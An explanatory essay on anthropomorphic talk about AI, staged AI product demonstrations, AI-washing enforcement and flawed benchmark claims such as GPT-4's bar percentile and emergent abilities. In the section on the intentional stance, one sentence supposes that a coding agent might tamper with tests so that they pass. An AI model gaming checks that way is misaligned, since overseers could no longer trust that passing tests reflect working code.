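Abercrombie and colleagues recommend judging human-like features by context. Shouting at a robot vacuum cleaner for missing a spot carries little risk, but selling a dialogue system as "empathetic" invites people to confide in it. This seems better than a general ban on "I", which would make a cooking assistant awkward to use and would not stop a companion chatbot from expressing love in the third person.

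### Whether likening machines to people demeans people

Much of this criticism concerns users' false beliefs about software, but Bender also objects to what users come to believe about each other. In her February 2026 lecture, she argued that the research and sale of AI dehumanise people. She uses the word for failing to perceive somebody as fully human, for acts that express this failure, and for the experience of being perceived or treated this way. In her account, being fully human includes having an inner life and a point of view.

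She begins with two metaphors. Some neuroscientists describe the brain as a computer, and technologists describe the computer as a brain. She quotes Alexis Baria and Keith Cross, who argue that together these metaphors give the human mind "less complexity than is owed" and the computer more wisdom than it deserves. In 1985, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a related complaint about educationists who wrote of teaching as if it meant building up conditional reflexes.

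Bender's sharpest example concerns disability. In 2021 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then at Google, discussed whether language models could understand anything without seeing or hearing. He drew on the writings of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind, to argue that no particular sense is necessary for people to form concepts. Bender argues that because he could not show that models have inner lives or relationships, his comparison likened Blind and Deafblind people, on the basis of their disability, to something plainly not human. She found the same argument in a 2026 comment in *Nature* on artificial general intelligence.

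A defender could answer that the comparison relies on Keller having understood the world. If someone argues that a system can't understand because it can't see, then a blind person who understands is a legitimate counterexample, and citing her acknowledges that she understood. This is logically correct, but it doesn't address Bender's complaint that disabled people have to serve as the example. The counterexample also shows less than its users tend to want, since it removes one reason for denying that models understand but gives no reason to think they do. A writer could make the same limited point by asking which senses a learner needs and why, without comparing any group of people to a product.

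Whether talk about human-like machines lowers people's regard for each other is an empirical question. *LLMorphism* (2026) describes how this might happen. People first attribute minds to language models because the models produce fluent language, then draw the reverse inference and see themselves as language models. Freire and colleagues likewise suggest that people who treat machines as human may start to think of humans as machines. These hypotheses have a plausible mechanism, and Bender's argument would be much stronger if experiments confirmed them.

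Two of her other points do not depend on such an experiment. Human-like software can hide the people behind it. OpenAI publicised the help of 260 physicians, who annotated 600,000 outputs for ChatGPT Health, because doctors lend the product prestige, but the many little-known workers who label data get no such mention. Designers who imitate a human being must also choose whom to imitate. Apple released Siri in 2011 but added African American voices only in 2021. Abercrombie and colleagues cite a UNESCO report's objection that assistants with female voices and subservient replies reinforce the idea that women are there to take orders. Users often direct gendered insults at such systems, some of which have responded meekly. A company can cause this kind of harm even if every customer knows that the assistant is software.

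### A neural network made of goats

In May 2026 Adrian de Wynter, a researcher at Microsoft and the University of York, built a small neural network inside the 1999 strategy game Age of Empires II. According to Windows Central's *I read this Age of Empires II essay on human attributes*, he used the game's map editor to make logic gates from palisade walls, grass and bridges, with goats carrying the signals. These were NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Engineers can build any digital circuit from NAND gates, so in principle the game could run any computation, including a language model.

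His network is a perceptron, the simplest kind of artificial neuron. It has two inputs and two weights, each either 0 or 1. One gate checks whether the first input equals the first weight, another does the same for the second input and weight, and the network outputs 1 only if both match. De Wynter wanted it to learn the AND function, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. During training, a circuit compares the network's output with the correct answer and updates the weights if the two differ. Once both weights are 1, the network computes AND.

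In *If LLMs Have Human-Like Attributes, Then So Does Age of Empires II* (2026), de Wynter asks readers to imagine copying a whole language model into the game. The same prompts would produce the same replies, but few people would see morality or understanding in the game's herds of goats. He concludes that whether people see these attributes in a system depends partly on the medium in which they encounter it, and that researchers need explicit criteria for measuring them. He says he is not arguing for or against the existence of these attributes.

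He also argues that many experiments on them prove nothing. Suppose researchers assume that a model can have something like anxiety and give it a questionnaire. If the scores indicate anxiety, the researchers have only confirmed what they assumed. If not, they can't tell whether the model lacks anxiety or the questionnaire was bad. He recommends a "null assumption", under which researchers report what a system does, for instance that it produces explanations, without treating this as evidence that it has or lacks a human trait. He surveyed more than 300 papers and, as Windows Central reports, found that over half assumed human-like attributes. Of those that set out to prove such attributes, 77% concluded that they existed.

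The advice about measurement is good, but the argument behind it is too strong. In any science, a failed experiment may be due to a wrong hypothesis or a faulty instrument, and scientists deal with this by testing the instrument separately. A positive result is also not circular if it could easily have come out the other way. The figure of 77% is suggestive, but one would see it if researchers were biased or if they tended to look for traits that were there.

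De Wynter's thought experiment with goats proves less than many readers thought. It shows that people's impressions change with the medium, but not whether the impression from the chat window or the one from the goats is closer to the truth. People may see no morality in the goats, but they wouldn't see any in a few neurons under a microscope either. *Turtles all the way down*, a newsletter reply from AXR Lab, makes a related point about emergence, the idea that complex systems can have properties that their parts lack.

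Journalists were less careful. 404 Media headlined its article *If AI Is Sentient Then So Is 'Age of Empires II'*, although the article quotes de Wynter's more modest summary that "we anthropomorphise too readily". Windows Central called the experiment a heavy blow to the idea that AI is close to general intelligence. That doesn't follow, because a language model running on goats would answer questions as well as the original, though very slowly.

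### The case for human words

The best reason to describe a model as though it were a person is that doing so often helps predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. A programmer who expects a coding agent to "try to make the tests pass" can foresee that it might fix the bug or tamper with the tests, neither of which she could work out from the network's weights.

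Describing a model as if it were a person fails where models differ from people. A person who can explain a legal doctrine fluently can usually name a real case, so a user who expects the same of a model may cite a case that doesn't exist. It is sensible to use the human description for prediction, except on tasks where it has been wrong.

In 2023, Shanahan and two colleagues suggested another way to keep the ordinary words, by treating a chatbot as playing a character. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) applies the idea to LaMDA, the Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine believed to be sentient. "LaMDA is in pain" is then acceptable as shorthand for "LaMDA is in pain within the fiction", just as one may say that Hamlet is angry. This works well for claims about feelings but less well for claims about abilities, because a character in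 a play can't produce correct sums unless the playwright can.

In 2023 *Nature Reviews Physics* recommended editing human-like language about AI out of publications. Some writers think that critics of such language have overcorrected. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues that many strong objections to human-like language assume that a simple training objective can only produce simple processing. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, yet it produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. The analogy shows that a simple objective can lead to complex abilities, but only studies of particular networks, like the one trained on Othello, can show that it has. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that denying every likeness between models and people is itself a bias.

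That bias appears in publishing rules. Lin quotes guidelines from the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science which state that language models "are unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He objects that this builds a sweeping theory of the mind into a policy for authors. It also doesn't help authors decide what to do with a particular piece of output. A journal worried about invented references could require authors to check their references.

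## Staged demonstrations and exaggerated product claims, 2023 to 2025

A company can make software look more capable than it is, without describing it in human-like language, by demonstrating it under conditions the audience doesn't know about. Demonstrations are persuasive because viewers feel they have checked the claim themselves. Lawyers and regulators use the term "AI washing" for false or exaggerated claims about AI made to customers or investors. Between 2023 and 2025, companies misled people by editing a video, hiding human operators and workers, choosing a flattering task and advertising unfinished features.

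### Google's edited Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google launched Gemini, its rival to the model behind ChatGPT, with a video of a person talking to it while drawing, shuffling cups and holding up objects. Gemini appears to watch, listen and answer aloud at once. The BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* describes a scene in which Gemini can't tell what a rubber duck is made of until the person squeezes it and mentions the squeak. Google's staff had actually shown Gemini a photograph of the duck, asked about the material, and then typed that it squeaked when squeezed.

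The editing also hid how much help Gemini had received. In the video, a hand silently makes three gestures and Gemini recognises rock, paper, scissors. According to *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a blog post that Google published alongside the video, Gemini described the fist on its own as a person knocking on a wooden door. It named the game after staff showed it all three pictures together and hinted that it was a game. For the cup trick, staff typed out the rules, a format for recording where the ball was and two worked examples. Chen admitted that swapping two empty cups sometimes still fooled Gemini. In the video, Gemini also seems to invent a geography game on seeing a map, but staff had described the game in their prompt.

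Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson compared the video with the blog post and questioned Google, which confirmed that it had used still images and text (Deseret News, 2023). Google had disclosed some of the editing in an opening caption about shortened sequences and in a line about reduced delays that viewers could see only by expanding the video's description (Kelley Drye, *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*). Google vice president Sissie Hsiao nevertheless called the video "completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*).

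Her defence is fair for the answers, which Gemini did produce, but not for the questions, because the video leaves out instructions that made some of the answers possible. This omission matters more than the missing delay, because faster computers can shorten a delay, but a user who has to tell the model that it is looking at a game has already done much of the interpretation.

In September 2024 Google made the video unsearchable on YouTube after an inquiry by the National Advertising Division (NAD), the American advertising industry's own watchdog. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) records that NAD did not rule on whether the video was misleading. People can still watch it alongside the post explaining how Google made it.

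### Tesla's remotely operated robots

Tesla's staff helped its human-shaped Optimus robots during a demonstration, rather than beforehand as Google's staff had with Gemini. At an event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the robots mingled with guests, chatted and served drinks. Elon Musk had told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that the robots would walk among them, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk shows off bartending robots at a recent Tesla event*.

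A robot can follow a fixed script, choose its own movements, or carry out the movements of a human operator, as NeuroLogica Blog's *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024) explains. Optimus combined these methods at Tesla's Cybercab event. People familiar with the event told reporters that the robots walked using AI while employees elsewhere oversaw many of their interactions with guests, according to The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024). The blogger Robert Scoble had already learned much the same from an engineer. One robot, or the person speaking through it, told a guest, "Today, I'm assisted by a human; I'm not yet fully autonomous," according to Fortune (2025).

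An employee admitted when asked that human operators were involved, so the deception was not very determined, and TechSpot reported that many guests did not feel misled. Guests could ask questions and notice that some robots moved more stiffly than others. People who saw only short clips online had less information, and Musk's words on stage gave them no reason to suspect an operator. The event was good evidence that Tesla could build a robot body with steady balance and usable hands, but weak evidence that software could hold a conversation while mixing a drink.

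Tesla did not immediately respond to reporters. A week after the event, it posted a video promoting its Optimus robot's abilities. Axios' *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event* (2024) treated the video as Tesla's answer to the controversy.

### Hidden workers at Nate and Amazon

Nate was a shopping app that claimed to buy items from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that it did so without human involvement, according to the complaint described in *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets. The SEC alleges that Nate relied largely on contract workers who typed in the orders, and that Saniger knew it. He raised more than $42 million. Federal prosecutors, who brought a parallel criminal case, put the share of purchases that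 the software completed unaided at "effectively zero", as quoted in Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*. The workers were in the Philippines and Romania, according to Fortune's *The Justice Department has indicted the former CEO of a shopping app* (2025).

The news site The Information had reported in 2022, about three years before the charges, that Nate used human workers to complete orders. Investors would have found this hard to detect by trying the app, because a completed order looks the same whether a person or software enters the address. They needed to see the company's records of how orders were processed.

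Amazon's Just Walk Out is harder to judge. The system uses cameras, sensors and software to track what shoppers pick up, and Amazon charges them after they leave. In May 2023 The Information reported that more than 1,000 people in India had worked on the system, labelling video and reviewing purchases. By mid-2022 people were doing about 700 reviews for every 1,000 sales, against an internal target of 20 to 50. Few people noticed the report until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from most of its own grocery shops. The report then spread as a story about workers in India watching shoppers on camera in place of cashiers. The Information complained that its reporting had become distorted.

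Amazon called the new stories "erroneous". It said its staff mainly labelled video to improve the software, and checked purchases only in "a small minority" of visits where the software was unsure, as quoted in Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*. Both this and the figure of 700 can be true, since the system may have improved between 2022 and 2024, or a few complicated visits may have needed several reviews each. But "a small minority" could mean anything from 1% to 30%, and Amazon would have settled the matter better by giving the share of visits than by issuing a denial.

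Accounts also differ on why Amazon pulled the system from its grocery shops. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports an executive's explanation that people buying a lot of groceries want to see a running total, but also The Information's earlier finding that the system had improved more slowly than Amazon expected. Amazon kept selling the system to other retailers. Critics who treated Amazon's case as the same as Nate's made it look worse than the evidence allowed, because Amazon's software did some of the work, while Nate's investors allegedly paid for software that did none.

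### Devin's Upwork job

Cognition Labs chose which jobs to show when it launched Devin in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer". Wu (2024) said in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* that Devin could carry out engineering tasks involving thousands of decisions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quoted the company's claim that Devin had completed real jobs on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. One video showed Devin taking on an Upwork job that involved running someone else's software for spotting road damage in photographs.

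In April 2024 Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through the Devin video frame by frame and repeated the job himself. The client had asked for instructions on running the software on a rented Amazon server, but Devin did not provide them. Much of its impressive-looking debugging was fixing errors in files it had just written, as TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks* also notes. Brown finished in about 36 minutes, while the times visible in the video suggested that Devin had taken hours. He uses coding AI himself but objected to the claim that Devin had done the job and earned money for it.

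Even if Devin had done that job perfectly, one success would not have shown how often it succeeds. Cognition's launch post offered a better guide than the video, a score of 13.86% on a standard bug-fixing test. That was far above the scores of earlier systems, but Devin still failed about six times in seven.

In January 2025 three researchers at Answer.AI, a small research company, reported on a month of using Devin for their own work. Devin completed three of the 20 tasks, failed 14, and gave inconclusive results on the other three. TweakTown's headline gave a failure rate of 85%, which includes the inconclusive tasks. Without them, the rate was 70%. The sample was small, and the researchers chose the tasks themselves.

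### Siri features that Apple advertised early

In June 2024 Apple previewed a version of its voice assistant, Siri, that could use a person's messages and calendar, see what was on the screen and act within apps. In one example, a user asked when her mother's flight would land, and Siri worked it out from her email and current flight data. Apple then used these features to advertise the iPhone 16, which went on sale that September. In one advert, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man she had met at a café a couple of months earlier.

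In March 2025 Apple announced a delay and withdrew the adverts, which had run for months. John Gruber, who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, pointed out that Apple had never let a journalist try the features or see them outside its own film. Nover's *Apple faces false advertising lawsuit over AI promises* quotes a Bloomberg report that the features were a "barely working prototype" when the promotion began. Apple's marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, later rejected the charge of "demoware", meaning software built only to be shown. He and the head of software, Craig Federighi, said the company had a working version but had found it too unreliable to release.

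Both accounts could be true, since a prototype that usually fails can still work on camera. But Apple was also selling phones, and its website had listed the Siri features and several others under the heading "Available Now". BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Apple Discontinue or Modify Availability Claims* (2025) reports that NAD found Apple could not support the heading when it first used it. Most of the other features arrived between October 2024 and March 2025. Apple disagreed with the finding but said it would follow the recommendations.

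Buyers also sued Apple, which settled for $250 million in a deal filed in May 2026, without admitting wrongdoing. The Next Web reported that the deal covers roughly 36 million phones and put the payment at $25 to $95 each. If owners had claimed for every phone, the payment would have been about $7 per phone before legal costs. GadgetBond's *Apple Siri AI settlement could pay $61 per iPhone* (2026) estimates at least $61 per phone, which implies claims for at most about four million phones.

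### When the abilities arrived

Several of these companies were showing abilities that they or their competitors later sold.

| What the company showed | When | When customers could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: spoken conversation about live video | December 2023 | Developers in December 2024; Gemini phone app in spring 2025 |
| Apple: Siri that uses personal information and the screen | June 2024 | September 2026, as a beta (an unfinished public version) |
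| Nate: software that shops on any website | 2019–2022 | In part from January 2025, with OpenAI's Operator |
| Cognition: an agent that does freelance programming jobs | March 2024 | No clear date; coding agents could do many such jobs by 2026 |
| Tesla: a robot that chats and serves drinks unaided | October 2024 | Not by December 2025 |

The gap between demonstration and release was about a year for Google and two years and three months for Apple. AI Engineer's *Building a Multimodal Study Agent with Gemini* (2026) treats real-time conversation, audio and video as ordinary components that developers can combine. Apple released the new Siri, which it had used Google's Gemini models in training, on 14 September 2026 with a waiting list, as iGeeksBlog's *Siri AI is finally here in iOS 27* (2026) reports. At first it was available only in English and not on iPhones in the European Union. Engadget's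 *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) found in early testing that it could answer complex questions and carry out multi-step requests.

Nate had run out of money by early 2023, so its investors did not benefit when shopping agents arrived later. Operator, one such agent, had users enter their payment details themselves, so it was less automatic than Nate had claimed to be.

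In October 2025, Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus robot practising martial arts and said the movements were "AI, not tele-operated", Fortune reported. That December, an Optimus fell over backwards at a public event after raising its hands to its head as though taking off a headset. Tesla trains the robots with workers who wear headsets and motion-capture suits, so the gesture could have come from an operator or from the training data.

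A staged demonstration is good evidence about the current product and the company's honesty, but poor evidence about how soon the ability will arrive. People could talk to software about a live scene within about a year of the staged Gemini video of late 2023. The robot bartending shown at the Optimus event was still not available a year later.

### Claims about today and claims about tomorrow

The claim that an app completes purchases without human involvement describes the current product, and it is false if people are typing in the orders. Apple's claim that Siri will be able to find a user's mother's flight is a prediction. Nobody can check it when Apple makes it, and a missed deadline doesn't show that the company lied.

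In practice, claims about what a product does now are not always easy to separate from forecasts, because a demonstration usually makes both. A video of software working suggests that it works now, even if the narrator gives a later release date. A forecast also implies that the company currently has reasonable grounds for it. If Apple's engineers knew in September 2024 that the features Apple was advertising failed most of the time, the advertisements were misleading then, even though Apple eventually delivered the features.

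American law roughly separates forecasts from claims about existing facts. A 1995 statute protects companies in many private lawsuits over forecasts that carry meaningful warnings, but it does not protect false statements about existing facts. Consumer cases also consider what was true on the day of sale. Simpson Thacher's *The Ad Standard Monthly Update January 2026* (2026) describes a California court dismissing a suit by customers whose product later lost some features, because the advertising had been true when they bought it. The same reasoning would hurt Apple, because people who bought an iPhone 16 for the new Siri did not have it at purchase and went about two years without it.

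Investors have a harder case, because share prices depend mostly on expectations, which can be wrong without anyone having lied. South Korea's National Pension Service leads a separate suit arguing that the delays cost shareholders billions. Apple asked the court to dismiss it in February 2026, calling the link between the share price and securities fraud "a massive and unsupported leap", according to AppleInsider's *Lawsuit over delayed Siri features reaches massive $250M settlement* (2026).

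### What American regulators punished

The SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, have mainly pursued claims about current products and services. The table is based on their orders and announcements.

| Company, agency and date | Claim | What the agency said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | Its AI used clients' data to choose investments | It had not built this | $225,000 fine |
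| Global Predictions, investment adviser (SEC, March 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not support the claim | $175,000 fine |
| DoNotPay, legal services (FTC, September 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could stand in for a human lawyer | It never tested whether the output matched a lawyer's | $193,000 and a notice to past subscribers |
| Presto Automation, restaurant technology (SEC, January 2025) | Its drive-through system removed the need for people to take orders | The vast majority of orders needed human help | Order to stop, no fine |
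| Workado, software for detecting AI-written text (FTC, April 2025) | It was 98% accurate | An independent test found 53% on general text | Order to have evidence for such claims, no fine |

Delphia is the clearest case, because it admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had not used its clients' data and had no algorithm for doing so, yet kept claiming otherwise until 2023. Presto resembles Nate on a smaller scale, because people elsewhere helped take the restaurant orders that its software seemed to take. The SEC did not fine Presto, citing its cooperation, corrective steps and weak finances.

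Workado's detector guessed whether a person or a program had written a text. The FTC said Workado had trained it to classify academic writing but sold it for text in general. The agency's consumer protection chief said the detector had done no better than a coin toss. A teacher who trusted the advertised accuracy might have wrongly accused many pupils of using AI.

The DoNotPay case was one of five that the FTC announced in September 2024 as Operation AI Comply. Three of the others involved businesses that promised customers an income from online shops supposedly run with AI. In one of them, Ascend, the FTC estimated customers' losses at $25 million or more. These three cases resembled old get-rich-quick schemes more than exaggeration about a new technology.

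The fines were small, with the three in the table totaling $593,000. Apple's settlement with iPhone buyers was more than 400 times as large. Private lawsuits therefore look like the stronger deterrent, at least for companies with millions of customers. But Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) notes that both sides in the Apple case acknowledged that there had been few consumer class actions on the subject.

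### Enforcement since January 2025

Regulators continued to bring these cases after Donald Trump returned to office. The FTC finalized its order against DoNotPay in February 2025, and it brought and completed the Workado case under its new Republican leadership. That August it sued Air AI, which had told small businesses that its software could replace their sales staff. The SEC set up a unit in February 2025 whose duties include pursuing AI washing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. The case against Saniger in April 2025 was the first AI-washing case that the SEC and the Justice Department brought under the new administration, according to Debevoise's *The SEC and DOJ Signal Continued Focus on AI Washing* (2025).

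The clearest reversal concerned Rytr, a writing tool that was the fifth target of Operation AI Comply. The FTC had objected that subscribers could use it to generate detailed fake reviews. Two Republican commissioners dissented, and one, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in 2025. That July the White House told the FTC to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation, and in December the FTC set aside the Rytr order. The reversal did not change the rule against false claims, because the case was about what customers might do with the product, not whether Rytr had exaggerated its abilities.

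The SEC's total caseload has shrunk. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) counts 583 enforcement actions in the year to September 2024, 456 the next year and 348 the year after. Civil penalties fell from $2.1 billion to $343 million over the same period. These totals cover every kind of misconduct, so they don't show whether AI cases have become rarer. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the SEC says it has shifted its effort from record-keeping violations to fraud, and fraud cases often take two years or more to produce results. If so, results from its current investigations would appear from 2027 onwards.

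In some recent fraud cases, AI was only a false promise used to attract victims. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit against two shell entities accused of impersonating real financial advisers in WhatsApp groups and taking $12.5 million from more than 300 people. The AI trading signals they offered did not exist. Counting such a scheme as AI washing overstates the amount of AI-washing enforcement, because the SEC would have had a fraud case even if the signals had not been called AI.

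WilmerHale also reports that the SEC, which polices inflated claims about AI, now has an Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics. The office's name matches Trump's new, inflated name for AI.

The SEC's attention is now moving from small firms to large ones. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, said in October that the agency was examining what AI companies tell investors (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Investors were worried about a bubble and circular deals, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund each other's purchases. Many of the statements at issue are forecasts, such as how much computing power customers will want in 2030. To punish a false forecast, the SEC would have to show what the executives knew when they made it, which is harder than showing that people entered Nate's orders by hand.

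## How test scores become claims about abilities

A test score looks like sounder evidence than a company's video because the questions are fixed and outsiders can often repeat the test. AI researchers call a standard test a benchmark, which is a set of data and a scoring rule that they agree to use to compare systems. But even an accurate score can lead to an exaggerated claim, because someone has to infer an ability from answers to particular questions.

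### From a set of tasks to "general AI"

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces this process through two famous benchmarks. One was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation). Its creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30, and discarded those with licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for systems to improve. The tasks they kept mostly asked software to classify English sentences or pairs of sentences. They averaged the results into one score and named the set after language understanding. In January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, a harder successor, and called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

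The scores were reported accurately. The exaggeration came from the test's name and Microsoft's interpretation of it. Raji and colleagues compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They argue that making a benchmark larger wouldn't solve the problem. Their other example, the picture collection ImageNet, was enormous, yet 45% of its images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India.

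A test has construct validity if it measures the ability people say it measures, and GLUE lacked it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition, and nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

Bender goes further in her encyclopedia article, holding that claims about a model's "capabilities" are unsupported without a theory of how the system does better than chance. That is too strict. A driving examiner has no theory of how a learner's brain steers a car, but after watching half an hour of driving she can reasonably expect the learner to drive similarly in future. Her inference works because the test resembles later driving and because human skills tend to come in familiar combinations. Software combines skills differently, so a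 model may pass an exam without the other skills that people who pass it usually have.

Contamination is a separate problem, in which a model's training data include the test questions. The model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a critique of claims about general intelligence in language models, points out that outsiders can't rule this out when companies keep their training data secret, though they can sometimes find hints of it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) noticed that models did worse on the 2025 exams of an American school mathematics competition than on the 2024 exams, although human competitors had done better in 2025.

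### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The ABA Journal article *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* was typical of the coverage.

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the percentile came from. The exam's organisers publish no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), he found that the figure matched an unofficial chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. Of the 710 people who sat it in Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 were repeating it. GPT-4's score of 298 out of 400 therefore ranked higher than it would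 have among people who took the exam in July.

| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers in Illinois | 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July test-takers in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last two rows are less certain, because Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve and estimate its width (his abstract gives 48 instead of 45 for people who passed).

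He also checked the score itself. GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, almost the same as the 75.7% in the original study. But the result depended on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question and 79.5% when given worked examples, which would place it at the 64th and 87th percentiles of first-time test-takers. The essay marks, which made up half the total, were less reliable. The graders were lawyers who were also among the study's authors. They had no official marking guide, and they compared GPT-4's essays with sample "good" answers whose own marks were unknown.

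The original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. He seems to be right about the percentile, since few readers of "the top 10% of test-takers" would assume that the group consisted largely of people who had failed the previous summer. But GPT-4's result is still remarkable. Its score of 298 was comfortably above 270, the most common pass mark, while GPT-3.5, the previous model, was at about the 2nd percentile among first-time test-takers. Whether GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job is a separate question. Martínez notes that the exam covers general law that doesn't match the law of any state, and that lawyers' work doesn't consist of answering multiple-choice questions.

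### "Sparks" and sudden abilities

In the same month, Microsoft researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". They had tested an early version of GPT-4 and thought it could reasonably count as "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. Because the standard benchmarks might have been in GPT-4's training data, they relied heavily on tasks they made up, such as drawing a unicorn in a programming language meant for diagrams and writing a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

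Inventing tasks reduces the risk of contamination, but it does not solve the problem that Devin's Upwork video had. Readers saw the examples the researchers had chosen, usually without a success rate, from a version of the model that outsiders could not test. The researchers admitted that their approach was subjective and informal. Their examples were good evidence that GPT-4 could do a surprising range of things, but they did not show how reliably it could do them.

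The other major claim of the period was that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. This idea was useful to people selling larger models, and it worried those who feared what such models might do.

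In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of the sudden jumps in language models' test scores came from the scoring method. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. If only a completely correct answer counts, the model's expected score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden jump. If each correct digit earns credit, the same models' scores rise steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%.

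Others think this explains only some of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, says that modular arithmetic and some translation tasks still show jumps when researchers change the measure. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some of the smooth measures can improve even when a model gets no better at the task. One of them, the Brier score, adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On questions with four options, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, and one that always gives each option 25% averages 0.75. The second model's score is twice as good, although both models ignore the question.

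Schaeffer and his co-authors made a good case that many abilities are more predictable than they had seemed. They did not show that the abilities were unreal, although the word "mirage" in their title can suggest this. For someone who needs a bank balance, four correct digits out of five are useless, so the right measure is one that counts only fully correct answers, even if it makes improvement look abrupt.

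### Apple's puzzles

Flawed tests can also make a model look worse than it is. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested "reasoning" models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with five disks, but models began to fail at seven or eight, and their accuracy soon fell to nearly zero. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

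In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) found a serious mistake in Apple's use of another puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat. Apple's researchers kept the boat at three seats as they added pairs, and marked the models down for failing to solve versions with six or more pairs, which have no solution with three seats.

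Lawsen's explanation of the Hanoi failures is weaker. He argued that the models knew the method but stopped because the list of moves would be too long. He reported that they did very well when he asked instead for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. But by his own estimate of ten tokens per move, a solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, far below the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40 moves. A model's decision to stop later does not explain that error. Asking for a program was also a poor test of reasoning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook exercise and the models had probably seen the solution many times. Lawsen acknowledged that he had run too few trials for firm statistics.

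The revised Apple paper drops the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles but keeps its main conclusion. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Hanoi, the model failed at about eight disks and above, even when they asked for only a few moves at a time. On river crossings that have a solution, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs in a four-seat boat, and struggled most with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. Apple's finding about Hanoi held up, while much of the apparent collapse on river crossings came from the test's unsolvable puzzles.

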